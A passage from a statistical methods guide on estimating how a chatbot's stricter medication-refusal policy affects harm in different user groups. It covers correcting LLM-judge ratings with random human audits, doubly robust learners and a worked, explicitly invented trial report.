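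In a randomised trial with a random audit, the operator knows both π and ρ. Averaging over who gets audited turns Ỹ into Y, and averaging over who gets the mitigation then turns φ̃ into the CATE on human-rated harm. Neither step requires m, μ̂₁ or μ̂₀ to be right, so errors in them make the estimate noisier without biasing it. This holds only if every kind of conversation has some chance of being audited and the random draw depends on nothing about the conversation except the recorded information used to set ρ.

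Machine-learning researchers call this correction prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that its basic formula for an average is the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, compare the random audit to random assignment of a treatment. Random audits and random assignment both replace an assumption about unseen data with random selection that the researcher controls. An operator can therefore change its judge and expect the same answer with a different margin of error.

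The full procedure is:

1. Run the judge on every conversation.
2. Set ρ for each combination of arm, group and range of scores, save it, and draw the audit with a random number generator.
3. Mix the audited conversations from both arms and send them to human raters who don't know the arm or the judge's score.
4. Split the data by user. On the training part, fit m to the audited conversations, then fit μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ by predicting Ỹ from the users' characteristics in each arm.
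5. On the other part, compute Ỹ and φ̃. Swap the parts and repeat.
6. Average φ̃ within each named group, or regress it on characteristics, as with the ordinary DR-learner.

If raters use a scale, the operator can repeat the analysis for each cut-off, setting Y = 1 for ratings beyond it. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) develops a cross-fitted estimator of this kind for trials of language-model systems where there are few human ratings.

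### The ill users again

In the medication trial, raters who missed 10% of harms under the old policy and 50% under the stricter one turned an effect of +6 points on ill users into −1.1. Suppose those were the judge's errors, along with its 2% false-positive rate. The trial has 2,000 ill users in each arm with one conversation each, and people rate 200 conversations per arm. With the judge's verdict as m, the expected results are:

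| | Old policy | Stricter policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags, of all 2,000 | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| Harms the judge missed, among the 200 audited | 2 | 16 |
| False alarms, among the 200 audited | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Correction, in points | −0.8 | +6.3 |
| Corrected harm rate | 10% | 16% |

The correction for the stricter policy is (16 − 3.4) / 200 = 6.3 points. Each missed harm found in the audit moves the estimate by half a point, so a few careless human ratings could matter.

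For one arm with N conversations and n audits, the variance of the corrected harm rate is

Var(Y)/N + (1 − n/N) × Var(Y − m)/n.

The first term would remain even if people rated everything. The second is Mozer's formula for the noise from auditing only a sample. Var(Y − m) is 0.028 under the old policy and 0.093 under the stricter one. This makes the two arms' variances 0.00017 and 0.00048, and the standard error, the square root of their sum, is 2.6 points.

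| Data used | Expected estimate, in points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's verdicts only | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| The 400 human ratings only | +6 | 3.3 |
| Both, with the verdict as m | +6 | 2.6 |
| Both, with m learned from the audit | +6 | 2.5 |
| Human ratings of all 4,000 | +6 | 1.1 |

With a standard error of 2.6, an estimate of +6 has a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points. The human ratings alone would give an interval from about −1 to 13, which includes zero. To match the corrected estimate's precision without a judge, people would have to rate about 340 conversations per arm instead of 200. The gain in precision is modest because this judge is inaccurate. If it had missed only 10% of harms in both arms, the standard error would have been 2.0.

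Learning m from the audit helps a little because the judge is sometimes wrong. Under the stricter policy, 83% of flagged conversations and 9% of unflagged ones are harmful, and m uses those rates in place of 1 and 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with yes-or-no ratings this is equivalent, in large samples, to PPI++, which multiplies the verdicts by the best constant. If the verdicts are unrelated to the human ratings, that constant is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human ratings.

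More than 80% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the audit. Doubling the number of users without rating more conversations would cut the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.5, while doubling the audit would cut it to 1.9.

The judge-only row is the most misleading because its interval is narrow, from −3.0 to +0.8, and excludes the true effect. Landesberg and Narayan observed the same failure with real model outputs in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). They collected replies from five model configurations to 4,961 prompts, used the small model GPT-4.1 nano to judge them, and treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. The 95% intervals computed from the raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions.

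Calibrating the judge to a sample of GPT-5 scores removed most of the error, but intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the calibration contained the true value only 15–52% of the time. Adding a residual correction like the one in Ỹ, and refitting the calibration in each of many resampled datasets, raised this to about 95%. The standard deviation of φ̃ already includes the audit's noise, but with few audited conversations an operator should use resampling as a check. The experiment shows that a cheap judge can be corrected towards an expensive one, but it did not compare either judge's scores with human ratings.

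### Correcting within each arm and group

A common shortcut is to calculate the judge's average error once, over all audited conversations, and add it to both arms. This correction cancels when the analyst subtracts one arm from the other. Mozer shows that this leaves a bias equal to the difference between the arms' average errors, whatever the size of the audit. For the ill users, the estimate stays at −1.1, with a bias of −0.8 − 6.3 = −7.1 points.

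Correcting each arm separately fixes the average effect, but the estimated effects for the groups can still be wrong. The table adds the healthy users, for whom the judge makes the same errors and the true effect is −3 points.

| How the analyst calculates the correction | Ill | Healthy | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −1.1 | −5.4 | −4.6 |
| Once for the whole trial | −1.1 | −5.4 | −4.6 |
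| Once per arm | +2.3 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Once per arm and group | +6.0 | −3.0 | −1.2 |

In the third row, the average effect is exactly right, but the estimated harm to ill users is less than half its true size. The judge misses more harm among ill users because more harm occurs among them, and averaging the correction over the whole arm assigns part of the correction they need to healthy users. The judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in both groups, so an operator could check that it is "equally accurate" for everyone and still make this mistake.

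Ỹ avoids the problem because the correction from each audited conversation applies only to the user who had it, and so only to that user's arm and group. A simple random audit of the whole trial would therefore give unbiased group estimates, but it could leave a small group with too few ratings. Suppose a trial of 10,000 users includes 500 who take the drug that is dangerous to stop, half of them in each arm. A 4% audit would include about ten drug takers per arm. At the old policy's 10% harm rate, about one of the ten in that arm would have come to harm. Drawing the audit separately within each arm and group lets the operator choose in advance how many users to audit in each. It could audit half the drug takers and 2% of everyone else, and dividing by ρ would keep the overall average right.

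Landesberg and Narayan use an audit to check whether a calibration fitted on one model's outputs also works for another's, by testing whether the average of Y − m is zero for each model. The calibration passed for three of the four other configurations. It failed for the fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, overstating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini failed when judging its own answers. An operator whose judge is the same model as the chatbot should expect this kind of problem.

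Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 labels per model for the test, which may be too few to detect errors that matter in a safety trial. For ill users under the stricter policy, the judge's average error is 6.3 points. With 50 ratings, the standard error of that estimate is 4.3, so the test would usually miss the error. With 200 ratings, the standard error is 2.2. As they point out, an arm can also pass the test as a whole while the judge is still wrong about groups within it. It is safer to apply the correction whether or not the test finds an error.

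### Choosing which conversations to audit

Many companies have people review only the conversations that an automated system has flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not missed harms. For the ill users, removing the false alarms would give harm rates of 9% under the old policy and 8% under the stricter one, an apparent benefit of 1 percentage point. Weighting cannot correct for the missed harms, because ρ is zero for the conversations that contain them.

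An audit can still favour some conversations. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, show that the most precise design makes ρ proportional to the standard deviation of the human rating among similar conversations. People then rate more of the conversations whose ratings are hard to predict. With the same 400 ratings, the best probabilities for the ill users are:

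| Conversations | Harmful | Audit probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy, flagged | 83% | 17% |
| Old policy, not flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Stricter policy, flagged | 83% | 18% |
| Stricter policy, not flagged | 9% | 13% |

This design assigns about 240 of the 400 ratings to conversations that the judge cleared under the stricter policy, and it reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 2.3 points. Gao and colleagues found a similar improvement on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Their method, which also chooses conversations as it goes, needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

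The operator does not know these standard deviations in advance, so it needs a pilot. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with errors in AI-labelled treatments, recommends starting with a few hundred blind checks. These should cover every category of record that will get its own correction, including records that the AI did not flag. A second wave of checks then goes where the pilot suggests it will help most. The same plan suits AI-labelled outcomes, provided the operator saves the audit probabilities from both waves. The operator should also keep every ρ well above zero, because if a pilot of 20 conversations happens to contain no harm, a rule based on its standard deviation would stop auditing that kind of conversation.

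Operators who check audit results as they arrive will get false findings more often if they stop as soon as an ordinary 95% interval excludes zero. Gao and colleagues construct intervals that stay valid whenever the operator stops, but these are for an average rating rather than a difference between groups.

### What happens when a probability is estimated

The guarantee against bias depends on knowing π and ρ. If the analyst estimates them, the bias of φ̃ at x is the sum of two parts. The first is the usual doubly robust bias, the error in π̂ multiplied by the errors in μ̂₁ and μ̂₀. The second comes from the audit. Within each arm it is the average of

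((ρ − ρ̂)/ρ̂) × (m* − m),

where m* is the true average human rating among conversations with the same characteristics, arm and score. The analyst subtracts the untreated arm's average from the treated arm's, after multiplying them by (1 − π)/(1 − π̂) and π/π̂.

Errors therefore bias the result only in certain pairs. In a rollout without randomisation but with a proper audit, the second part is zero, so a bad judge cannot bias the result even if π̂ is wrong. In a randomised trial with an unknown audit probability, the first part is zero, so bad outcome models do not bias the result, but the analyst still needs either ρ̂ or m to be right.

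Suppose raters fail to complete a fifth of the audited conversations that the judge cleared under the stricter policy, perhaps because these are long. The probability that a cleared conversation is rated is then 8%, but the analyst uses 10%. If m is the judge's verdict, the audit adds only 6.4 points for missed harms instead of 8, so the estimated effect is 4.4 points instead of 6. If m instead predicts the correct 9% harm rate for these conversations, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is right. If m predicts 4.5%, halfway between the verdict's 0% and the correct rate, the estimate is 0.8 points too low.

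*Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* proves a similar result for the mDR-learner, a doubly robust learner for trials in which some outcomes are missing. This learner is the special case of φ̃ where m = μ̂_A, so it doesn't use a judge. Its bias depends on two products: the outcome models' errors times the propensity model's errors, and the outcome models' errors times the errors of the model of which outcomes are missing.

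In simulations with 400 to 3,200 people, the mDR-learner did better than an ordinary DR-learner fitted only to people with known outcomes. When outcomes were missing mostly in one arm, learners restricted to complete records could estimate differences between people where none existed, because of the same uneven smoothing that affects the T-learner. An operator that discards unaudited conversations and audits one arm more heavily risks the same error.

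The mDR-learner's weakness is that it can give audited prediction errors large weights. With π = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, each error has a weight of 20. If ρ were 0.01, the weight would be 200. Pryce and colleagues suggest taking the median over several random splits. They also propose a second learner, the mEP-learner, which adjusts the outcome models instead of adding weighted errors to the pseudo-outcome. Its estimates were steadier than the mDR-learner's, but it did less well when effects changed abruptly between kinds of people.

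### Raters who skip disturbing conversations

A rater who opens a conversation about self-harm may close it without rating it. The operator knows the probability that it sent the conversation to a rater, but not the probability that the rater would then rate it. The correct ρ in the formula is the product of the two, so the operator no longer knows ρ when raters can skip conversations.

Suppose raters skip half the harmful conversations among the ill users and none of the harmless ones. The audit then loses only 26 of its 400 ratings, 10 under the old policy and 16 under the stricter one. If the analyst treats those conversations as unaudited and keeps ρ at 0.1, the corrected harm rates are 9.5% and 12%, and the estimated effect is 2.5 points instead of 6. Without any assumption about the skipped conversations, the effect could be anywhere from −2 to +11 points, before allowing for sampling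 error.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat skipped ratings as missing data. They estimate the average rating that a given population would give a system. They use the content and the rater's characteristics to model the chance that a rating is completed, and give more weight to completed ratings of the kinds that often go missing. They also ask a language model to rate each conversation as if it were a person with the rater's characteristics. These persona ratings help to predict the human ones, just as the judge's score helps to predict Y. The estimate is valid if the product of the errors in the weights and the predictions shrinks fast enough as the sample grows, so either can be fairly poor if the other is good.

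Tests of the method used three datasets. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from the PRISM collection, with GPT-5's ratings standing in for human ones. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, with 25 human ratings each. The tests varied how often ratings went missing, how far the raters and conversations differed from the target population, and how good the persona ratings were. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true average.

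| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona ratings only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a more flexible version of PPI++ | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The two PPI methods assume that ratings are missing completely at random and that the rated conversations resemble the target ones, and they failed badly when neither assumption held. The last two rows differ only in how they obtain the weights. Dividing one estimated probability by another is unstable when the inputs are text, and fitting the ratio in one step worked much better. But coverage still fell short of 95% on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings. The researchers simulated which ratings were missing in all three datasets, so the tests don't show how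 well the method works when real raters skip conversations for their own reasons.

All such methods assume that, among conversations with the same recorded information, whether raters skip a conversation is unrelated to the rating they would have given it. This is plausible if raters skip whole topics that the operator has labelled. It fails in the example above, where raters skip conversations because of the harm itself and the judge missed half of those harms under the stricter policy.

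The operator can do better by collecting the missing ratings. Raters should have a "skip" button that records a reason, and the operator should send skipped conversations to trained staff who have agreed to read such material. If there are too many, it can send a random quarter of them and divide ρ by four for the skipped conversations. The audit probability is then known again, as long as the second group rates every conversation it is sent.

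### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older method inverts the misclassification formula from the previous section:

corrected harm rate = (flagged rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the ill users this gives (10.8 − 2) / 0.88 = 10% under the old policy and (9.7 − 2) / 0.48 = 16% under the stricter one, again an effect of +6 percentage points. The analyst estimates a and b from the audit, separately for each arm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the corrected rate that contained the true value about 95% of the time in simulations.

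The correction makes the estimates less precise. Under the stricter policy, the estimate of b comes from only about 32 harmful conversations, and dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles every error. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the effect on ill users has a standard error of 4.1 points, which is worse than the 3.3 from ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues also compared their method with human ratings alone on Chatbot Arena. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile there, but one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

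The error-rate method doesn't require the audited conversations to contain the same share of harm as the trial. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this by calibrating their own method on samples in which 30% or 70% of cases were positive, when the true share was about 51%. Their method's estimates were off by 14 points, while those based on error rates were off by less than one point. The error-rate method therefore suits an operator that has only an old collection of rated conversations, chosen to include plenty of harm.

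The correction still requires the judge to have the same error rates in that collection as in the trial, and a new mitigation can easily change them. If the operator measured a and b on old-policy conversations and applied them to both arms, it would estimate an effect of −1.3 points on ill users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that when a judge's accuracy differs between arms, applying the same rescaling to both cannot fix the estimate, but human labels from both arms can measure or bound the error.

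In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) suggest restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range when there are very few ratings per group. This introduces some bias but reduces noise. In their tests, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 30% when they also grouped conversations by the judge's confidence. The method is less suitable for supporting a claim that a mitigation harms a group, because the size of the bias is unknown and the interval around the estimate may not account for it.

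### When double robustness adds nothing

In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, a direct method that generated new replies from each model configuration and averaged their calibrated scores ranked pairs of configurations correctly 94.4% of the time. A doubly robust estimator, which they had expected to do best, ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly.

The reason is that their doubly robust estimator also used logged replies from one model, reweighted to represent the replies another model would have given. Two models rarely write the same long text, so the weights added noise. Only 19–49% of the logged replies fell in the range typical of the other models, excluding one that was nearly a copy of the logged model. This is an extreme failure of overlap in which the treatments are whole replies.

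A trial does not need such weights, because each arm contains real replies from its own policy. The weights in φ̃ depend only on π and ρ, which the operator sets. The finding is therefore a reason not to estimate a new policy's effect from old logs, but it doesn't count against the audit-corrected learner. The study's direct method also relied on an audit-style residual correction to get valid intervals.

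### What the human rating leaves out

Correcting the estimate with the audit sample bases it on the human raters' opinion instead of the judge's. Carlson and Dell write that the validation data "define the researcher's measurement objective". If the raters are wrong, a larger audit gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Suppose the human raters recognise every harm that follows an answer but only half of those that follow a refusal. Two thirds of the ill users harmed under the stricter policy had been refused an answer, so the raters would record a harm rate of 10.7% for ill users under that policy instead of 16%. The corrected estimate of the effect would then be +0.7 percentage points instead of +6. The tests in this section would not reveal the error, because they all compare the judge with the same raters.

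Adding more model judges does not help either, because judges may agree when they share the same error. Carlson and Dell found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the errors were most strongly correlated among commercial frontier models.

Reweighting the raters to match the affected users by age, gender or education solves at most part of the problem. Guerdan and colleagues' method can do this, but it assumes that panel members and people in the target population with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings on average. A healthy rater of the same age and education as an ill user may not know what it means to run out of a medicine. To check the assumption, the operator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as ratings by people who have the illness or follow-up reports from a random sample of the affected users.

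## Checking and reporting a claim that some groups are helped and others harmed

Even when the outcome measure is sound, a learner produces many estimated effects, and some will look harmful by chance. Before reporting that a policy harms a group, an operator should check whether effects vary at all, whether the predicted effects match the experimental results in each group, and whether the finding holds after correcting for the number of groups examined.

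### Testing whether effects vary

A mitigation with the same effect on everyone still gives a spread of estimates, because the estimates contain noise. Yu (2026), in *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, tests whether the true CATE has a variance above zero. The test uses the doubly robust pseudo-outcome φ. If effects vary, the CATE predicts φ with a smaller squared error than the average effect does, and the gap equals the variance of the CATE:

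Var(τ(X)) = E[(φ − average effect)²] − E[(φ − τ(X))²].

Yu computes the two terms on different users. If they were computed on the same users, they would be almost identical when the effect is constant, and the usual standard error would no longer be valid. Both terms use the same nuisance models so that the models' errors cancel when one term is subtracted from the other. In simulations with a constant effect, 50 characteristics and 250 to 2,000 people, the test wrongly detected variation 3.8–5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%, compared with 14–99% for two older tests.

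The test has little power when harm is rare. In the medication example, the effects on ill and healthy users have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 58 points for φ, so the variance of the CATE is 0.4% of the variance of φ. At that ratio, a trial of 10,000 users would detect the variation about 6% of the time, and reaching 80% power would require about 13 million users. Yet the same 10,000-user trial easily detects the 9-point difference between ill and healthy users when the operator compares them directly. An operator that named illness in advance should therefore make that comparison whatever the general test finds.

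### Comparing predicted effects with the experiment

Analysts often average a learner's predictions over a group and report the result as the group's effect. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines group bias as this average minus the true group average treatment effect (GATE). A randomised trial can estimate the GATE without any learner.

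In the earlier X-learner example, smoothing turned the medication policy's estimated effects into +2.4 points for ill users and −2.1 for healthy ones. The estimated average over everyone is exactly right, and the typical error for a user is 1.8 points, half what it would be if the operator assumed the same effect for everyone. But the estimate for ill users is 3.6 points too low.

This happens because learners minimise error over all users, and errors that cancel out across the user base may not cancel out within a group. Adding a group label to the model may not help, because regularisation can shrink the label's effect or remove it. Persson and colleagues say the problem affects even models that are unbiased for individuals, which is true only if "unbiased" means right on average over everyone. If the predictions were right for every kind of user, their group averages in percentage points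 would be right too.

To test for group bias, the analyst divides the measured bias by its standard error and checks whether the ratio is beyond ±1.96. The standard error comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled copies of the trial. With several groups, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of groups, which for two groups moves the cut-off to ±2.24. In a new trial with 2,000 ill users, the measured bias would be about −3.6 with a standard error of 1.5. The ratio would be −2.4, which is beyond both cut-offs, so the test would detect the bias.

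Subtracting the whole measured bias B̂ from each prediction would replace the learner's error with the trial's noise. Persson and colleagues subtract only γB̂. If the true bias is b and the standard error of B̂ is σ, the expected squared bias that remains is

(1 − γ)²b² + γ²σ²,

which is smallest when γ = b² / (b² + σ²). For the ill users γ is 0.85, and the corrected prediction is 2.4 + 0.85 × 3.6 = 5.5 points. In a smaller group with a standard error of 3.6, γ would be 0.5. The analyst has to estimate b, however, and squaring a noisy estimate exaggerates it. If a group had no bias at all, plugging in B̂ for b would give an average γ of about a third instead of zero.

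Persson and colleagues tried this at the travel company Booking.com in a test of a free benefit, with 18.5 million sessions in each arm. The company's model, trained on a test from a year earlier, predicted a much narrower range of effects across countries than the experiment showed. The bias, in standard deviations of the countries' experimental effects, ranged from about −2 to more than +4 among the smallest countries and stayed within ±1 for the five largest. Some of the spread among small countries is noise in the experiment. Subtracting the full measured bias increased the worst underestimate by nearly one standard deviation. The shrunken corrections avoided this.

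An operator should check corrected predictions on new users, because the correction has already fitted them to the first trial. The correction also shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount, so it can't show that most of the harm falls on ill users who take a drug that is dangerous to stop. If the operator only wants to state a group's effect, it can report the direct difference or the average of φ without using the predictions.

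#### Ratios of harm rates

Averaging the differences in harm rates across a group gives the difference for the whole group, but averaging ratios generally does not give the whole group's ratio. Suppose a policy raises the harm rate from 5% to 10% in half of a group and leaves it at 20% in the other half. The ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The whole group's harm rate rises from 12.5% to 15%, a ratio of 1.2. Weighting each ratio by baseline harm gives the whole group's ratio, (5 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 25 = 1.2.

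The simple average can be too low as well as too high, although Persson and colleagues state that it can only be too high. If harm instead stayed at 5% in one half and doubled from 20% to 40% in the other, the simple average would still be 1.5, but the true ratio would be 1.8. In the medication example, every group starts at 10%, so the simple average of the ratios is correct.

### Groups named in advance and groups found in the data

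If a mitigation does nothing and an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The largest apparent harm can also be big: in a trial of 10,000 users divided into 20 equal groups, with a 10% rate of harm in both arms, the worst-looking group would show an increase of about 5 percentage points on average, purely by chance.

A Bonferroni correction for 20 groups tests each at 0.25%, which takes about 90% more users for the same power. The operator can avoid most of this cost by naming a few groups before the trial. Medical journals and the US drug regulator require researchers to register such groups in advance, as Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) note in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. But an operator that looks only at registered groups may miss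 one that nobody thought of. Their method searches for such groups while keeping the search separate from the test:

1. Split the users at random into two parts.
2. On one part, use any learner to build a score S(x) that predicts the effect. The score may be biased or noisy.
3. On the other part, estimate the best linear predictor of the CATE from the score. Its slope is Cov(τ, S) / Var(S). In a randomised trial, regressing φ on S estimates it.
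4. Still on the second part, sort users by score into, say, five groups, and estimate the average effect in each.
5. Compare the recorded characteristics of the groups with the highest and lowest scores.
6. Repeat with many random splits and report the medians of the estimates, p-values and interval limits.

A slope of 1 means that the score is on the right scale, while a slope of 0 means either that effects don't vary or that the score doesn't track how they vary. In one simulation, estimates from a random forest trained on 500 people showed clear apparent differences in effect, although the treatment did nothing. The linear predictor removed 68% of the error, and the test correctly gave no evidence of an effect.

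For rare harms, the slope is much easier to detect than the variance in Yu's test. If the score correctly separated ill from healthy users in a trial of 10,000, the slope on the 5,000 held-out users would be 1, with a standard error of 0.23. However, the slope test depends on how good the score is.

The sorted groups also depend on how well the score ranks users. If it ranked them perfectly, the fifth of users with the highest scores would be the ill users, and the effect in that fifth would be +6 points. If only half of that fifth were ill, the effect would be 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = +1.5 points, and the harm to ill users could easily go unnoticed. In step 5, the operator would still see that 50% of the top fifth were ill, compared with 12.5% of the rest, and could then name ill users as a group for the next trial.

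Analysts can also project estimated effects onto users' characteristics. *The As-If Machine* did this with its causal-forest estimates, using characteristics chosen in advance. In the first of its two experiments, six coefficients had p-values below 0.05 before correction. Only familiarity with the topic remained significant afterward, and the second experiment gave the same result. Age was not significant after correction in either experiment, but its coefficient was −0.21 in both, with uncorrected p-values of 0.010 and 0.015. Such close agreement between two independent experiments is stronger evidence than either corrected result suggests, so failing a correction doesn't prove that a characteristic is irrelevant.

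### Checking a rollout against a small trial

If a rollout was not randomised, the operator can randomise the policy for a small share of users to get an experimental difference to compare with its predictions. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (Cui and Yang, 2026) provides a formal test for this comparison. The analyst divides the trial's users into groups by their recorded characteristics, for example by estimated propensity score. In each group, the analyst subtracts the average prediction from the experimental difference and divides by the standard error. If the predictions are accurate, the sum of the squared results follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group. Another version of the test uses only the largest discrepancy, which suits errors confined to one or two groups.

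A failed test may come from hidden confounding or a poor model. To tell these apart, the analyst sets aside some rollout users and compares the model's predictions with the difference in outcomes between those who had the mitigation and those who didn't. Predictions that match the rollout but not the trial point to hidden confounding. If they match neither, the model is poor, and there may be confounding too.

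Cui and Yang tried the test on a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned 4,218 pupils to small or regular classes. They treated 10% of the pupils as the trial and the rest as the rollout. Two of the four learners failed the test even though class assignment was random in both parts, so a failure alone is poor evidence of confounding. When the researchers made assignment in the rollout depend on facts about schools that were left out of the learners' data, all four learners had low average p-values, from below 0.01 to about 0.07.

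Passing the test is weak evidence if the trial is small. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, unrecorded drug use raised the estimated effect on ill users from 6 to 8.4 points. With 2,000 ill users, the trial's estimate of this effect has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the test would usually miss the 2.4-point discrepancy.

Cui and Yang found that the test had the most power when they grouped trial users by the variable missing from the rollout. If the small trial recorded drug use, the operator could compare the predicted effect of 8.4 with the trial's effects of 18 for drug takers and 2 for other ill users. The expected discrepancies are 2.8 and 4.0 standard errors, so the prediction would almost certainly fail the test. A prediction of 6, the correct average, would probably fail too, because neither subgroup has an effect of 6. In Cui and Yang's simulation, too, the missing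 variable changed the treatment's effect as well as who got it. A failure with this grouping therefore shows that the predictions are wrong for the subgroups, but not that confounding is the reason.

### Intervals from pretrained causal models

Some newer models, called causal foundation models, learn from many simulated datasets and then estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. They give an interval for each user's effect. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026) show in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models* that combining these into an interval for a group makes the group interval too narrow. They tested CausalPFN, one of these models, on a benchmark with 4,802 people per dataset. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time for groups of more than 30 people. The interval for the average effect over everyone contained the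 true value in only 8 of 40 datasets.

CausalPFN combines the uncertainties for individual users as if the errors were independent. But a model that overestimates the effect on one user tends to overestimate it on others too, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. If the errors of any two users have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over k users is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With the benchmark's ρ of 0.02, this factor is about 11 for a group of 500. CausalPFN's intervals for single users are somewhat too wide, which offsets this a little, but the formula still implies that the interval for a group of 500 would contain the true average effect only about 55% of the time.

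Schulman and Bynum's team added components that predict a group's effect jointly. Across six benchmarks, the new intervals for the overall average contained the true value in 89–90% of datasets, compared with 53% for CausalPFN, but in only 71–78% on the benchmark above. An operator with a randomised trial can more simply use the pretrained model's predictions as outcome models in φ and calculate the interval from the variation in φ.

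### A report on the stricter refusal policy

To judge a claim about groups, a reader needs the report to give the fit, overlap and rating errors for each group. The example report below is invented and covers a trial of the stricter medication policy. Sorting users into groups in an earlier trial had singled out those taking the drug that is dangerous to stop, so the operator named them as a group before this trial began.

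- Estimand: the effect of assignment to the stricter policy on the chance that a clinically trained rater would judge a user's conversation harmful, whether for what the chatbot wrote or for what it left out. The effect is in percentage points over 30 days, among adults who used the chatbot in the month before the trial.
- Assignment: random by user, with a 50% chance of each policy. The analysis includes all 20,000 users, including those who stopped using the chatbot.
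- Ratings: a model judge rated every conversation, and people rated a random audit sample of 2,860 without knowing the arm. The judge wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless conversations in every group and both arms.
- Groups: four, all named before the trial, with intervals widened to hold for all four at once.

| | Ill, takes the drug | Ill, other | Pregnant, not ill | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
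| Users | 1,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 15,600 |
| Share given the stricter policy | 50% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Harm under old policy, predicted and observed | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Harm under stricter policy, predicted and observed | 22%, 28% | 13%, 12% | 8%, 11% | 7%, 7% |
| Harms the judge missed in the audit, old policy | 3 of 25 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 78 |
| Harms the judge missed in the audit, stricter policy | 36 of 70 | 18 of 36 | 6 of 11 | 26 of 54 |
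| Effect, in points | +18.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −3.1 |
| 95% interval | +10.4 to +25.6 | −3.0 to +7.0 | −8.5 to +10.5 | −5.8 to −0.4 |
| Effect with μ̂₁ lowered by 3 points | +18.0 | +2.0 | +1.1 | −3.1 |
| Effect with treated users' weights halved | +15.0 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −3.1 |

The observed harm rates were corrected using the audit. Without the correction, the judge's missed harms would have hidden most of the damage to drug takers. The outcome model predicts too little harm for this group under the stricter policy, so halving the weights in the stress test lowers their estimate from +18 to +15. The +18 estimate therefore relies on the random assignment, which the operator controlled.

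If the rollout was not randomised, the second row would compare the average estimated propensity score with the share of each group that got the policy. The report would also give the lowest and highest scores in each group, how many users the analyst trimmed, and the result of any check against a small trial.

The estimand has to specify which users the trial measured the effect in, because users who take part in a trial can differ from the rest. If ill users often opted out of experiments and made up 10% of the trial instead of 20%, the average effect would be −2.1 points in the trial, compared with −1.2 across the whole user base. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz, 2026) extends the doubly robust learner to this problem by also modelling each person's chance of taking part. The method needs records of the characteristics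 that affect both participation and the effect.

### Keeping, redesigning or withdrawing the policy

In this report, the average effect is −1.2 points, with an ordinary 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.6, so the trial has not established that the policy helps overall. However, it has established serious harm to drug takers, who are 5% of users but, as the estimates imply, suffer about three quarters of the harm the policy causes.

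These results justify a redesign because the harm is concentrated in one group, the likely cause is the refusal to answer questions about stopping the drug, and the policy appears to help most other people. The operator could return drug takers to the old policy at once, then write an exception that gives them a tapering schedule and a route to a prescriber. If the exception brought their harm back to 10% and changed nothing else, the average effect would improve from −1.2 to −2.1 points. The operator would need a new trial to confirm this, since an exception that other users can trigger may bring back some of the harm the policy prevents.

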